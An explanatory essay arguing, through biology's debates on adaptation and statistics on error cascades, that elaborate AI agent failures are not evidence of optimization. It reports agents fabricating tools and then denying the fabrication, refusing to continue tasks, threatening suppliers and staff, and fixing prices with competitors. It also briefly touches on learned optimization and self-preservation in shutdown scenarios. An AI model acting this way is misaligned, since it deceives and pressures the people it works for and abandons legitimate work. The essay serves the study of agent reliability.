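# Elaborate AI agent failures that serve no function, and why intricacy is not evidence of optimization

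## How complex design became evidence of selection

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to produce more of it) that works on a task by repeatedly writing out some reasoning, acting through a tool such as a command line or a web browser, and reading the result. Some agent failures are intricate. For example, an agent may work out a detailed theory of a fault that does not exist, or issue one command several hundred times. Does such intricacy show that something was optimizing, that is, pushing outcomes toward a higher score on some measure? Biologists have long asked the same question about organisms. They answer yes, but only if the intricate feature serves a function, and this condition is easy to forget when applying the argument to software.

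A run is everything an agent does on one attempt at a task, and a step is one turn of the cycle. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, counts one piece of reasoning plus one action as a step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) also includes the resulting observation, but grades only the thought and the action, which the agent itself produces. *Failure as a Process* calls a bad step an "error" and a bad final outcome a "failure". This distinction is useful because agents recover from some of their errors. The reward is a score that training adjusts the model to increase and that a test assigns to a finished run, for instance 1 if a repaired program passes its checks and 0 if it does not.

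In an invented example, an agent has to fix a program that prints the wrong date. At step 4 it wrongly concludes that the server's clock is drifting. Over the next ninety steps it writes a script to sample the clock, logs the samples, fits a drift rate to them and drafts a memo to the administrators with a table of corrections. It never fixes the real bug, a swapped day and month, and receives a reward of 0. Someone reading that run could easily feel that so much organized work must have served a purpose.

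### The argument from the eye

The feeling has a distinguished history, and most of it concerns the eye. Lewens (2008) recounts in *Adaptation* that Cleanthes, a character in Hume's dialogues on religion, says anyone who examines an eye will at once think of a contriver. The theologian William Paley used the eye as evidence of a divine designer, and Darwin counted it among the "organs of extreme perfection" that his theory had to explain.

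*Natural Language and Natural Selection* (Pinker and Bloom, 1990) describes the parts of the eye. A transparent outer cover bends light, and a lens with adjustable focus casts an image onto a sheet of light-sensitive tissue at its focal plane. A diaphragm widens and narrows as the light changes, muscles keep the two eyes pointing together, and nerve circuits detect edges, color, motion and depth. Many objects have many parts, but the details of each part of the eye make sense only given the other parts and the function of seeing. For example, if the light-sensitive tissue were slightly off the focal plane, even an excellent lens would cast a blurred image on it.

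Pinker and Bloom then argue from probability. Almost no arrangement of living tissue can form an image, so a process unaffected by how well an animal sees would be extremely unlikely to produce one that can. They consider several such processes, including genetic drift (random changes in gene frequencies), general laws of growth, and side effects of some other organ getting bigger. Natural selection differs because seeing well is itself a cause. Animals that saw slightly better left more offspring, so small improvements accumulated.

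*Did language evolve like the vertebrate eye?* (Botha, 2002) sets out the conditions Darwin attached to his claim that selection could have produced the eye. There must be a series of gradations from a poor eye to a good one, each useful to its owner. Eyes must vary, offspring must inherit the variations, and some of the variations must help as conditions of life change. Darwin's case therefore depended on a route by which selection could have produced the eye, as well as on the eye's perfection.

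Paley and Darwin both observed that the parts of organisms work together to do something, but Paley attributed this to a designer and Darwin to natural selection. Their disagreement shows that the inference has two steps. The first is to conclude that the arrangement is no accident, and the second is to identify the process that produced it. The second step is harder for AI agents than it was for Darwin, because more than one process could have produced their behavior.

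### Williams's rule

An argument this strong attracts overuse. Dawkins (2018), in *Foxes in the Show*, lists mistakes that biology students used to make, such as supposing that death from old age is an adaptation for clearing out the old to make room for the young. His foreword introduces the book that he credits with curing them, *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) by the American biologist George Williams. Williams called adaptation "a special and onerous concept that should not be used unnecessarily". He added that nobody should call an effect a function unless design, and not chance, clearly produced it. (By "design" he meant the work of natural selection.)

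Williams gives the example of a fox that runs repeatedly along its tracks in the snow. Its paws flatten the snow, which makes each trip easier, but this is an unavoidable effect of the paws, not their function. Similarly, Lewens notes that a screwdriver is good at levering the lids off paint tins, although nobody designed it for that. A useful effect is therefore not necessarily a function. If the agent with the date bug used all its allowed steps on the clock, and so never reached a command that would have wiped the disk, saving the disk would be only an effect of the clock theory.

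Dawkins allows, however, that selection could in principle favor broader paws because they flatten snow, provided the resulting path helped that fox and its family rather than foxes in general. A biologist who suspected this would presumably look for a feature of the paws that walking alone does not explain.

Biologists and philosophers disagree about what counts as an adaptation. The philosopher Elliott Sober, whose definition Lewens quotes, says that a trait A is an adaptation for task T in a population if and only if A became common there because of selection for A, where A's advantage was that it helped perform T. Lewens tests this definition with an imaginary case in which a fox is born, by chance, with a complete pair of working wings. It catches more chickens than other foxes, and its winged descendants take over the population. On Sober's definition, the wings are an adaptation for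 flying, even though selection did not build them. Williams, and later Gould and Vrba, also required that selection had shaped the trait.

The flying fox example is less far-fetched for trained models. During training, a model may produce an elaborate routine by chance, score well for an unrelated reason, and become more likely to repeat the whole routine. Selection would then explain why the routine is common, but not why it has the details it does.

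### "For an adaptive goal"

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould had suggested that the human language faculty might be a side effect of something else, such as a larger brain. To argue that it evolved through natural selection, Pinker and Bloom needed a general test for when to credit selection. Bloom later summarized their argument in three steps, which Botha reproduces: only natural selection explains the origin of adaptive complexity; human language shows complex design for the adaptive goal of communication; therefore, language evolved through natural selection.

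Botha also notices that the pair treat "complex design", "adaptive complexity" and "complex design for an adaptive goal" as interchangeable. The first is riskier than the last, because a reader who remembers only "complex design" will look for complexity, when the inference depends on the words "for an adaptive goal".

A deck of cards shows why. Fifty-two cards have about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, so whatever order comes out of a fair shuffle had a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67. Nobody suspects cheating on that account. If the cards come out sorted by suit from ace to king, everybody does, although that order was exactly as improbable as the other. "Sorted" is a description that anyone could have given beforehand, and hardly any orders satisfy it. The comparison that matters is a ratio:

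P(observation | selection for F) / P(observation | no selection for F)

Here F is some stated function. If an arrangement does F well and few others do, selection for F makes that arrangement much more likely, so the ratio is large. If the arrangement does nothing for F, the ratio is about 1 or lower, however long and detailed the arrangement is. The exact wording of the ninety steps about the clock is improbable, but so is the exact wording of any other ninety-step run.

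Pinker and Bloom recognized that a function can be invented to fit anything, so that even a lump of clay could be called superbly designed to fill exactly the space it fills. They give three reasons why biological functions are different. Biologists posit far fewer functions than there are organs, rather than inventing a new one each time. Every legitimate function contributes to survival and reproduction through a plausible chain of causes. There are also independent checks, such as unrelated lineages or human engineers arriving at the same solution, as with the eye and the camera. The clay's supposed function fails all three tests. For an agent, the natural counterpart of survival and reproduction is the reward, which someone has usually written down. Without such a criterion, "documenting clock drift" could be called the function of the failed run just because the run documented clock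 drift. Critics of adaptive explanations have long objected to such after-the-fact stories.

The test also requires that no other known process can account for the structure, though people quote this condition less often. Pinker and Bloom grant that ordinary physical and geometric laws produce some striking forms, mostly single parts or repeated patterns such as honeycombs and spiral markings. Biology also has more elaborate structures that selection did not produce. An agent that sends the same command four hundred times is producing a repeated pattern, so on the face of it, its behavior resembles the honeycomb more than the eye.

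Botha objects that the test only looks simple, because "complex adaptive design" and "evolutionarily significant function" each need further conditions that Pinker and Bloom mostly leave unstated. He also reports Sober's view that it is a waste of time to wonder whether "the human birth canal" is a product of selection, and that one should ask about its specific features, some of which may be adaptive and others not. Sober's point also applies to an agent's run, since some of its features may be products of optimization and others not.

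### Adaptation, byproduct and noise

In *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (1998), Buss, Haselton and colleagues sorted the products of evolution into three kinds. An adaptation is an inherited, reliably developing feature that exists because it helped its bearers reproduce while it was evolving, and its function is the way it helped. A byproduct has no such function and exists because it comes along with an adaptation. Noise is random variation unconnected to the adaptations. In a reading lamp's bulb, the light is the function, the heat is a byproduct, and small bumps in the glass are noise. The whiteness of bones is a byproduct of their calcium, which selection presumably favored for strength and not for color.

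The claim that something is a byproduct needs evidence too. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *Toward an adaptationist psycholinguistics*, ask anyone who makes this claim to name the adaptation behind the supposed byproduct, show that it is an adaptation, and show that the byproduct follows from it. Anyone who dismisses an agent's strange failure as a side effect needs to meet the same standard.

Trained models fit this scheme imperfectly. Adaptations are habits that training strengthened because they raised the reward, such as running the checks before handing in the work. Noise comes from the random values at which training starts and from each run, because a model usually picks its next word by a weighted random draw. Byproducts are traits that the same training produced without anyone scoring them.

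*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) provides direct evidence that training has byproducts. It reports that training a model on documents that describe two behaviors together can link them, so that fine-tuning (a further, narrower round of training) on one behavior makes the other appear. The link can stay hidden until the right fine-tuning exposes it, and it can form between behaviors that no single document mentions together. It is still unknown whether this happens in realistic large-scale training.

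Earlier work had shown that training on insecure code can make a model misbehave well outside coding, and that training on outdated bird names can give it a 19th-century persona. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 more datasets with surprising side effects, spread over eight behaviors. That figure doesn't show how common side effects are in ordinary training, because the researchers were looking for them. The odd behavior is a byproduct of the model's training, but it is the function relative to the search, which kept datasets because they produced that behavior. A claim about function therefore has to name the selection process it refers to.

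A failed run can also contain adaptations even though the run as a whole is not one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) lists distinguishing function from malfunction among the things philosophers commonly want from an account of biological function. It mentions a heart with a hole in its septum, the wall between the chambers. On accounts that ground function in a history of selection, such a heart still has the function of pumping blood, and its valves still show design for that function, though the hole does not. The agent's sampling script, log and tidy memo may all draw on skills that training rewarded, and we should expect them to look competent. Their competence is evidence about those skills, but it provides very little evidence about the clock theory that led the agent to use them.

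A single run also cannot be an adaptation in this sense, because Buss and colleagues require an adaptation to emerge reliably, and the clock investigation happened once. Training could have selected a tendency to pursue the first plausible cause at length, but it is very unlikely to have selected this particular investigation. If the run does have a design of its own, that design must have come from something other than selection during training.

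### Selection in training, search during a run

Any optimization behind an agent's behavior could have come from the agent itself. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system was optimized to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap holds water in because a person searched through possible designs for one that would, but the cap itself does no searching. The paper reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer by this definition because it searches through possible settings of the network, but the trained network may or may not be one.

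Suppose an agent writes ten versions of a function, runs the checks on each and keeps the version that passes the most. The agent is searching during the run, and the code it keeps can be designed to pass those checks even if nothing like it came up in training. Another agent might write good code on the first try, from habits learned in training. The two files could look identical, which is why Hubinger and colleagues argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behavior.

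The two processes can also aim at different things. In one of their examples, training rewards an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door happens to be red. The agent may learn to seek doors, or it may learn to seek red things, and the difference shows only when it meets blue doors and red objects that are not doors. So a run that earns no reward might still be well organized toward some other goal, and a reward of 0 does not by itself rule out optimization. The other goal does have to be one that somebody can state, though. Any system at all, Hubinger and colleagues point out, maximizes the objective "1 for doing what it in fact does, 0 otherwise". This is the lump of clay again. (They compare training to evolution as well, but call the comparison evocative and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny.)

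Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control*, a response to that work, argues that "optimization" covers two different activities. A selection process can try many options, evaluate each one, and output the best. A controller, such as a thermostat or a guided missile, gets one path, and each move changes which moves are available next. Either can sit inside the other. A chess program plays each real game once, as a controller, but picks its moves by searching through thousands of simulated games, and engineers often use a search to design a controller. An agent seems to combine the two in a similar way, since training selected its habits, it takes a single path through the task, and it may or may not compare plans along the way.

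Demski notes that optimization can be measured fairly objectively in a selection process, because the options and the score are explicit and one can compare the output with an option drawn at random. A controller's path doesn't provide such a comparison, so someone has to specify what else could have happened and often infer the goal as well, with no uniquely correct choice of either. Anyone who sees optimization in those ninety steps about a clock therefore needs to state the goal and explain what an agent without it would have done after the same mistake at step 4.

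## How one false belief grows into an elaborate run

After a mistake like the one about the server's clock, an agent with no goal of its own would probably carry on as if the mistake were true. This is because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each according to what is likely to come next given its context, which consists of the instructions, the results from its tools and everything it has written so far. Nothing in this procedure marks the model's own earlier sentences as doubtful. Once the context contains the claim that the clock is drifting, more text about a drifting clock becomes the likely continuation. From here on, a "belief" means a claim that an agent writes down or takes for granted and then acts on.

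### From one false statement to several

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) describes how one hallucination, a false or unsupported statement by a model, can lead to another, and calls this "hallucination snowballing". The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4, the leading models of the time, 1,500 yes-or-no questions, split equally among three topics: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. They chose these topics because a wrong answer would need a specific false claim to support it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. When asked in a fresh session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered that it is not.

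GPT-4 recognized 87% of its own false claims in this way, and ChatGPT 67%, so ignorance can't explain most of them. Both models began their answers with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before doing any working. A model of this kind can't reliably tell whether a large number is prime in the computation for a single token, so the first word was partly a guess, and the models then had to give a factorization that fit it.

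Telling the models to think step by step cut the error rate to zero on the senator questions and at most 10% on the prime number questions. But when GPT-4 still went wrong, it snowballed about 95% of the time, because a mistake in an early reasoning step led to further errors, as the hasty "no" had before. This is closer to an agent's situation, since agents normally reason before they act.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors of this type, where the model can answer correctly when asked in another form, from errors where the model seems to lack the information. The distinction matters for reading long runs because an agent can write pages supporting a claim it would reject if asked about it separately.

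The effect persists in newer models, though its size depends on how one measures it. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the successive factual claims in long answers from Qwen3, a family of openly available models, and computed the ratio

P(next claim unsupported | this claim unsupported) / P(next claim unsupported | this claim supported)

Larger models made fewer false claims overall, but an earlier false claim made more difference in a model about thirteen times the size of the smallest. In the smallest model, the chance of a false claim was 0.74 after a supported claim and about 0.80 after a false one, a ratio of 1.08. In the larger model, the chance rose from 0.29 after a supported claim to about 0.50 after a false one, a ratio of 1.71.

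Some of this could be due to the subject, because a model that knows little about a topic will make several mistakes about it. Chakrabarti therefore repeated the comparison using only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. A mixed answer can still have a hard stretch in the middle, so this solves only part of the problem. In a further experiment, Chakrabarti used a stronger model to help identify risky candidate tokens, then made those tokens less likely. This procedure reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74% across six models. The stronger model adds its own knowledge, so this isn't a clean test of snowballing. But applying the procedure only in the gap after a false claim prevented 21 to 60% of the false claims that would have come next.

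Chakrabarti also found that a model's uncertainty about its next token jumps when it begins a false claim, then falls by half within a single token. Its disagreement with the stronger model takes three to five tokens to halve. The quick drop in uncertainty may be part of why an elaborate false story reads so smoothly.

In a conversation, other people's questions can lead an agent to add to a false story. Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of vending machines, gives an example in its *Safety Report* (2025). An employee asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it was using Amazon. The agent described a script that filled a shopping cart and stopped before payment, though it had no such script. Asked for more, it named the browser software and a vault for the login cookies. When the employee doubted the tool existed, the agent said nobody could see it because it ran on a separate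 server. Finally, it supplied a name for the tool, five inputs and a checkout link that expired after fifteen minutes.

Andon Labs classifies this case as deception but warns that deception is hard to tell from hallucination. The denials could have served to please or placate the employee, but the amount of detail is poor evidence of that, because answering each round of questions required more detail.

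### A simulated business

The best-known elaborate failures of AI agents come from Vending-Bench, a test that Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs released in February 2025. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, they explain that they wanted to see how well an agent could run what was probably the simplest possible business. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location of a simulated vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, sets prices, and tells a sub-agent (a second model that handles the machine) when to restock. Each model made five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Whenever the agent writes something without using a tool, it gets an automatic message to continue its mission.

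Two of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, made a profit in most of their runs, and Sonnet did better on average than the one human who tried the task. Every model also had runs that failed.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent believed an order had arrived when it had not, then could not put the goods in the machine. It gave up and declared the business closed, intending to keep its remaining money. The simulation had no way to close a business, so it kept charging the $2 fee. At message 311 the agent sent an emergency email about unauthorized fees "after business termination". At message 359 it reported an "ongoing cyber financial crime" to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, but it got no answer because the simulation was not programmed to send replies from the FBI.

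When the automatic message arrived again, the agent refused to continue, saying that the business was dead and the FBI had its assets. Twenty messages later it wrote a fake federal crime database entry that cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by section number and listed $24 as stolen and $476 as under attack. It then issued a notice that the business was impossible under the laws of physics. At message 471 the agent announced complete silence, and its last message, number 1,076, was blank.

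Nearly every early step here is sensible given the step before it. If a business has closed, a further charge is improper; someone who keeps taking improper charges by computer seems to be committing cybercrime; and people do report cybercrime to the FBI. The trouble is at the start, where the agent believed that an order had arrived and that the business had closed, when neither had happened. The agent didn't need a plan to get from there to the FBI, since at each point it only had to write what would usually follow.

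In a stranger run, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. The goods did come, but Haiku had checked its inventory only once, before they arrived. It emailed the supplier legal threats every day, cutting the notice period from 30 days to one second. In one later letter it demanded $272.50 for the goods, $154 for 77 days of location fees at $2 a day, and at least $30,500 for the destruction of the business, a total of $30,926.50. The arithmetic is correct. By the end it was preparing what it called a "total nuclear legal intervention", with a court filing and a press release, while the daily fee used up its funds.

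Other runs failed less dramatically. In another Sonnet run, sales were poor because the agent had not worked out how to stock the machine, but it blamed the location and began looking into permits and a tax number for a new site. An o3-mini agent also mistook goods in transit for delivered ones and tried to find someone to resolve the issue. It later spent about 1,300 messages typing out its tool commands as ordinary text instead of issuing them.

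### Ways out

A false belief does not always last to the end of a run. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent said at message 245 that its business had failed, and by message 970 it was begging for something to do, such as writing a screenplay about a sentient vending machine. It then began telling its own situation as a third-person story. In the story, the dejected agent reluctantly checks its inbox and notices from the date on an email that the goods arrived after it tried to restock. The agent tried again, succeeded and made some sales. The story was no more useful in itself than the letters to the FBI, but it happened to include checking the email that showed the mistake.

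Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop that a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent ran in the company's office. On 31 March 2025, the agent made up a conversation with a "Sarah" at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that there was no such person, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon, to sign a contract. The next morning it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to security.

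The agent eventually noticed that it was April Fool's Day. It then recorded a fictional meeting with security in its notes, where it claimed to have learned that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. After that it went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or exactly how it ended. Unlike the earlier inventions, the meeting explained the whole false story and allowed the agent to stop telling it.

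### A misread delivery time

Most of the failures in Vending-Bench start with the same small error. After placing an order, the agent gets an email with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, it assumes the goods have arrived, though they may come later in the day. It tells the sub-agent to restock, and the sub-agent reports that the items aren't in the inventory. The agent could then wait for the email that confirms delivery or check the inventory again in the afternoon, but it tends to treat the missing goods as a problem that somebody has to solve.

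*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a study of hallucination in agents, has a category for actions that disregard what the agent has observed about its environment. One example is assuming that something in the environment has changed when it hasn't. The agents in the vending test made roughly this mistake, though it was somewhat understandable given the email.

What they should have done has a standard mathematical form, which *Beyond Memory* (2026) uses as the basis for a new agent design:

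b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t)

Here s_t is the true state of the world at time t, h_t is everything the agent has seen and done so far, and b_t(s) is the probability the agent should give to state s. If the inventory is empty on the morning of the delivery date, the agent should give most of the probability to "still on its way", some to "delayed", and very little to "stolen by the supplier". The proposed design keeps an explicit description of the world and has a separate component check each update for internal consistency and for support from the evidence. Only the evidence check would have helped Haiku much, because its letters were fairly consistent with one another, but checking the inventory again would have refuted them all.

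False claims also tend to persist across turns in other settings. In *MedBench v5* (2026), a test of medical models, leaving out or delaying information mostly weakened three models' control over unsupported claims they had already made, but barely changed how often they made new ones. The earlier claims carried over into later turns and contaminated the models' reasoning.

A rival explanation is that the agents ran out of memory. Each agent's memory held only about the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so early facts eventually dropped out. For nine models, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day memory filled up with the average day sales stopped. The correlation was 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. They concluded that growing input could not be the whole explanation.

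That correlation depends heavily on one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but would have needed until day 111 to fill its memory. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. The timing is better evidence for their conclusion. Sonnet went on selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, and Haiku stopped 24 days before, which is hard to explain if a full memory is the trigger.

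Even so, the length of the context may well have made things worse. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one, and Backlund told Latent Space that almost the main lesson of the test was that very full context windows crash the models. A long context may do the most harm when the agent has filled it with its own false story, which would reconcile these findings with the timing, but the test did not examine that.

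These models all date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones do much better. Backlund says they now survive the full simulated year every time. Andon Labs has replaced the original test with a second version, which adds difficulties such as delayed and failed deliveries, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average final balance of $15,514.70. Misconduct in the newer tests can be profitable. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes one such case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with its competitors.

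The older pattern still appeared in August 2025. When staff at one of Andon Labs' real shops were slow to handle some refunds, the company found a Claude 4 Sonnet agent writing about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and filling its records with practically meaningless tasks in the same style.

### Why these runs look designed

Haiku's letters have an addressee, an itemized claim, a deadline and a threat of what will follow, and each letter is more severe than the last. Real letters of demand have all these features, and a model that has learned to continue such letters will reproduce them, so the features are not evidence of a purpose, even though they easily suggest one. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* makes a related point about stories.

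The 2025 paper reports that models in its shutdown scenarios reproduced culturally familiar stories of self-preservation regardless of the situation, though it describes the experiment as only illustrative.

The order in the letters does come from a selection process, but one that had nothing to do with this vending machine. Lawyers put amounts and deadlines into letters because these get results. Training then rewarded the model for predicting documents of that kind, and a demand for payment with no amount would usually be a bad prediction. This explanation also meets Tooby and Cosmides's standard for a byproduct, at least in outline, because it identifies the selected ability (continuing documents in their usual form) and shows how the letters follow from it. The same ability accounts for the section number in Sonnet's crime report, and for the report's two amounts adding up to the $500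 the agent started with.

The deadlines show most clearly that nothing was adjusting the letters to their effect. A deadline works by giving the recipient a reason to act while there is still time. Thirty days does that, and perhaps one day does, but nobody can arrange a refund in one second. The letters grew angrier in an orderly sequence, but they became steadily less likely to get money out of the supplier. The goods had already been delivered, and Haiku could have been selling them.

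## How one error makes the next more likely

Every letter Haiku wrote to its supplier assumed the theft had happened, so one mistake about a delivery explains them all. A few striking runs can't show how typical this is, because that requires a large collection of runs with the wrong steps marked.

### Errors in 2,518 runs

Rahman and colleagues assembled such a collection for *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. It contains 1,851 runs of terminal tasks (which they call "computer use"), 565 runs of software repair and 102 runs of biological data analysis. The terminal and software runs come from 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so current agents may well make fewer errors.

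A step counted as an error if the agent committed to something beyond just reading a file, the decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. On this definition, a step isn't wrong merely because an earlier one was. Two annotators independently identified the first error in each run and agreed fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). For the remaining steps of the software and terminal runs, the researchers checked and standardized labels from existing datasets.

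In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

The researchers then had a language model sort 6,967 mistakes into cascade errors, which follow from an earlier mistake, and root errors, which do not. Root errors made up 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run, 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last. A second model agreed only moderately with the first on this distinction (kappa 0.64), so the exact percentages are uncertain, but its labels showed a similar decline.

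Root errors also made up about 69% of reasoning mistakes, but only 35% of mistakes in carrying out actions, such as invalid commands. A bizarre command late in a run is therefore more likely to result from an earlier error than to be a new one. Still, about two in five late mistakes were new, so a long bad run usually contains more than one root error.

Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs with an identifiable first mistake. They never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5% of these runs, and they caught it without a visible sign of trouble, such as an error message, in only about one run in seven. Recovery varied widely by setting. Software agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but solved the task in 72% of cases, because failing tests exposed the problem and passing tests confirmed the repair. Terminal agents noticed their first mistake more often but solved the task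 in only 19% of cases. Within each setting, agents that noticed the mistake recovered about as often as agents that didn't. Rahman and colleagues describe the recovery and detection findings as directional because they rest on smaller samples.

However, the annotators found no single turning point in 588 of the failed runs, or 43%. These runs seem to have gone wrong gradually, through several weak decisions, and are not included in the figures on recovery and detection.

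### Ten wrong steps in a row

Suppose an agent repairing software makes ten wrong steps in a row. How surprising is that? Someone who treats the steps as independent will take the 3% chance of an error after a correct step and multiply it by itself ten times:

0.03^10 ≈ 6 × 10^-16

That is about 6 in 10 million billion, and it makes the run look as though something must have been driving it. But only the first of the ten errors follows a correct step. Each of the other nine follows an error, and so has a probability of 40.4%:

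0.03 × 0.404^9 ≈ 9 × 10^-6

This is about 9 in a million. The assumption of independence has exaggerated the surprise by a factor of about 15 billion.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of an error after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Ten errors in a row, if independent | 6 in 10^16 | 2 in 10^13 |
| Ten errors in a row, if each depends on the last | 9 in a million | 4 in 10,000 |

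The 3% figure may be the wrong one to multiply, because it leaves out errors that follow other errors. The overall error rate in the software runs was 4.3% (737 of 17,117 steps). If we use that rate for every step in the independent case and for the first step in the dependent case, the gap is still more than 500 million.

A streak of errors could have started after almost any of the 51,365 correct steps in the terminal runs. With a 4 in 10,000 chance each time, we would expect roughly twenty streaks of ten or more errors, or somewhat fewer because runs end. If the steps were independent, we would expect about one such streak in a hundred million collections of this size. The first estimate assumes that only the previous step matters, which is surely too simple, but only an enormous correction would make independence plausible.

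Long streaks of errors are still unusual. In the software runs, nearly 60% of the steps that followed an error were correct, which gives an average streak of 1.7 errors. About 84% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself. But people pass around the strangest runs out of thousands, and ordinary dependence between steps would produce a few very long streaks in that many runs.

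Treating the steps as independent makes the denominator of the ratio for judging evidence of selection, P(observation | no selection for F), far too small. Each additional step then seems to strengthen the case for a purpose, even though most of the steps needed very little explanation after the first error.

Multiplying the success probabilities of individual steps is sometimes right. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula for an agent that has to get every step right. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the agent never corrects itself, it completes t steps with probability p^t. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a perfect run falls below one half after 69 steps.

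Suppose a mechanism has ten parts, each of which works in only 3% of its possible positions, and getting one part right does nothing to put the others right. If the parts were positioned at random, the chance that all ten would work is 0.03^10, so anyone who finds such a mechanism in working order has good reason to ask what arranged it. The eye is impressive for this reason. In a cascade of errors, however, the first wrong step helps to produce the second. The strength of the evidence for optimization depends on how many parts had to be right independently, and a ninety-step run built on one false belief may contain hardly any.

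### Whether the first error causes the second

The percentages from the labeled runs don't prove that errors cause further errors. Some tasks are too hard for some models, and a run on such a task will contain many errors even if none of them causes another. Suppose that 10% of runs have a 40% chance of error at every step, that the other 90% contain no errors, and that no step affects any other. The next step will then be wrong 40% of the time after an error and 2.5% of the time after a correct step, which is almost exactly the pattern in software engineering.

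In the real data, errors turned up in 259 of the 565 software runs, at an average of about three per run. A small group of hopeless runs is therefore probably not the whole explanation, though it could easily be part of it. The choice of explanation hardly affects the probability of a long streak. In the invented example, ten errors in a row starting at a given step have a probability of about 1 in 100,000, close to the figure for a cascade. Neither explanation requires the streak to serve a purpose, but it would take better evidence to tell whether one error *makes* the next more likely.

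One way to test whether one error makes the next more likely is to compare runs by the same model on the same task. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analyzed runs in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. In 515 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so neither its ability nor the task's difficulty can explain the difference. For each task, Lee listed the tools that most of the successful runs used. A call to a tool outside this list raised the chance that the next call would be too by 22.7 percentage points, more than double the usual rate.

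An unusual tool is not necessarily a mistake, and an agent that has chosen an unusual but sensible approach will make several unusual calls in a row. Lee also detected no difference between successful and failed runs in the first half. That counts against a single early wrong turn and is consistent with the 588 failures that had no turning point. A measure based on unusual tools would miss many false beliefs, because an agent investigating a clock that isn't drifting may use only the usual tools.

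Sinha and colleagues tested this more directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

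A turn counted as correct if the model properly updated the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the later errors were new mistakes in arithmetic or lookup rather than ones carried over from a bad total. The researchers suggest that the models were simply continuing their context, as in snowballing. Larger models did better when the history was free of errors, but their size did not protect them when it contained errors.

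Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning never referred back to those answers, so they seem to have done each sum from scratch. The difficulty of each step may matter too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could keep a counter that went up by one each time, though they had lost track of the running total.

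Wrong answers can also mislead a model on problems it would otherwise solve. *Pigeonholing* (2026) had models attempt each problem 50 times, with and without earlier wrong answers in the conversation. After two wrong answers, GPT-4.1's accuracy on each spatial reasoning problem was almost unrelated to its accuracy without them (a rank correlation of 0.13, not statistically significant). For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation was 0.73, so models differ considerably in how easily wrong answers mislead them.

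Agents that reason still produce cascades, even though reasoning removes the effect in a simple sum. This is probably because an agent's errors spread from its text into files, databases and plans that later steps depend on. The agent's later reasoning can be sound and still lead to a wrong result if it relies on a file the agent has already corrupted.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) call this pattern "history error accumulation" in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. In one of their examples, an agent builds a table from a database and forgets to exclude deleted records. Every later analysis uses that table, so the results are all too high and agree with one another. The agreement comes from one missing filter, but a reader might take it as a sign of careful work or careful deception.

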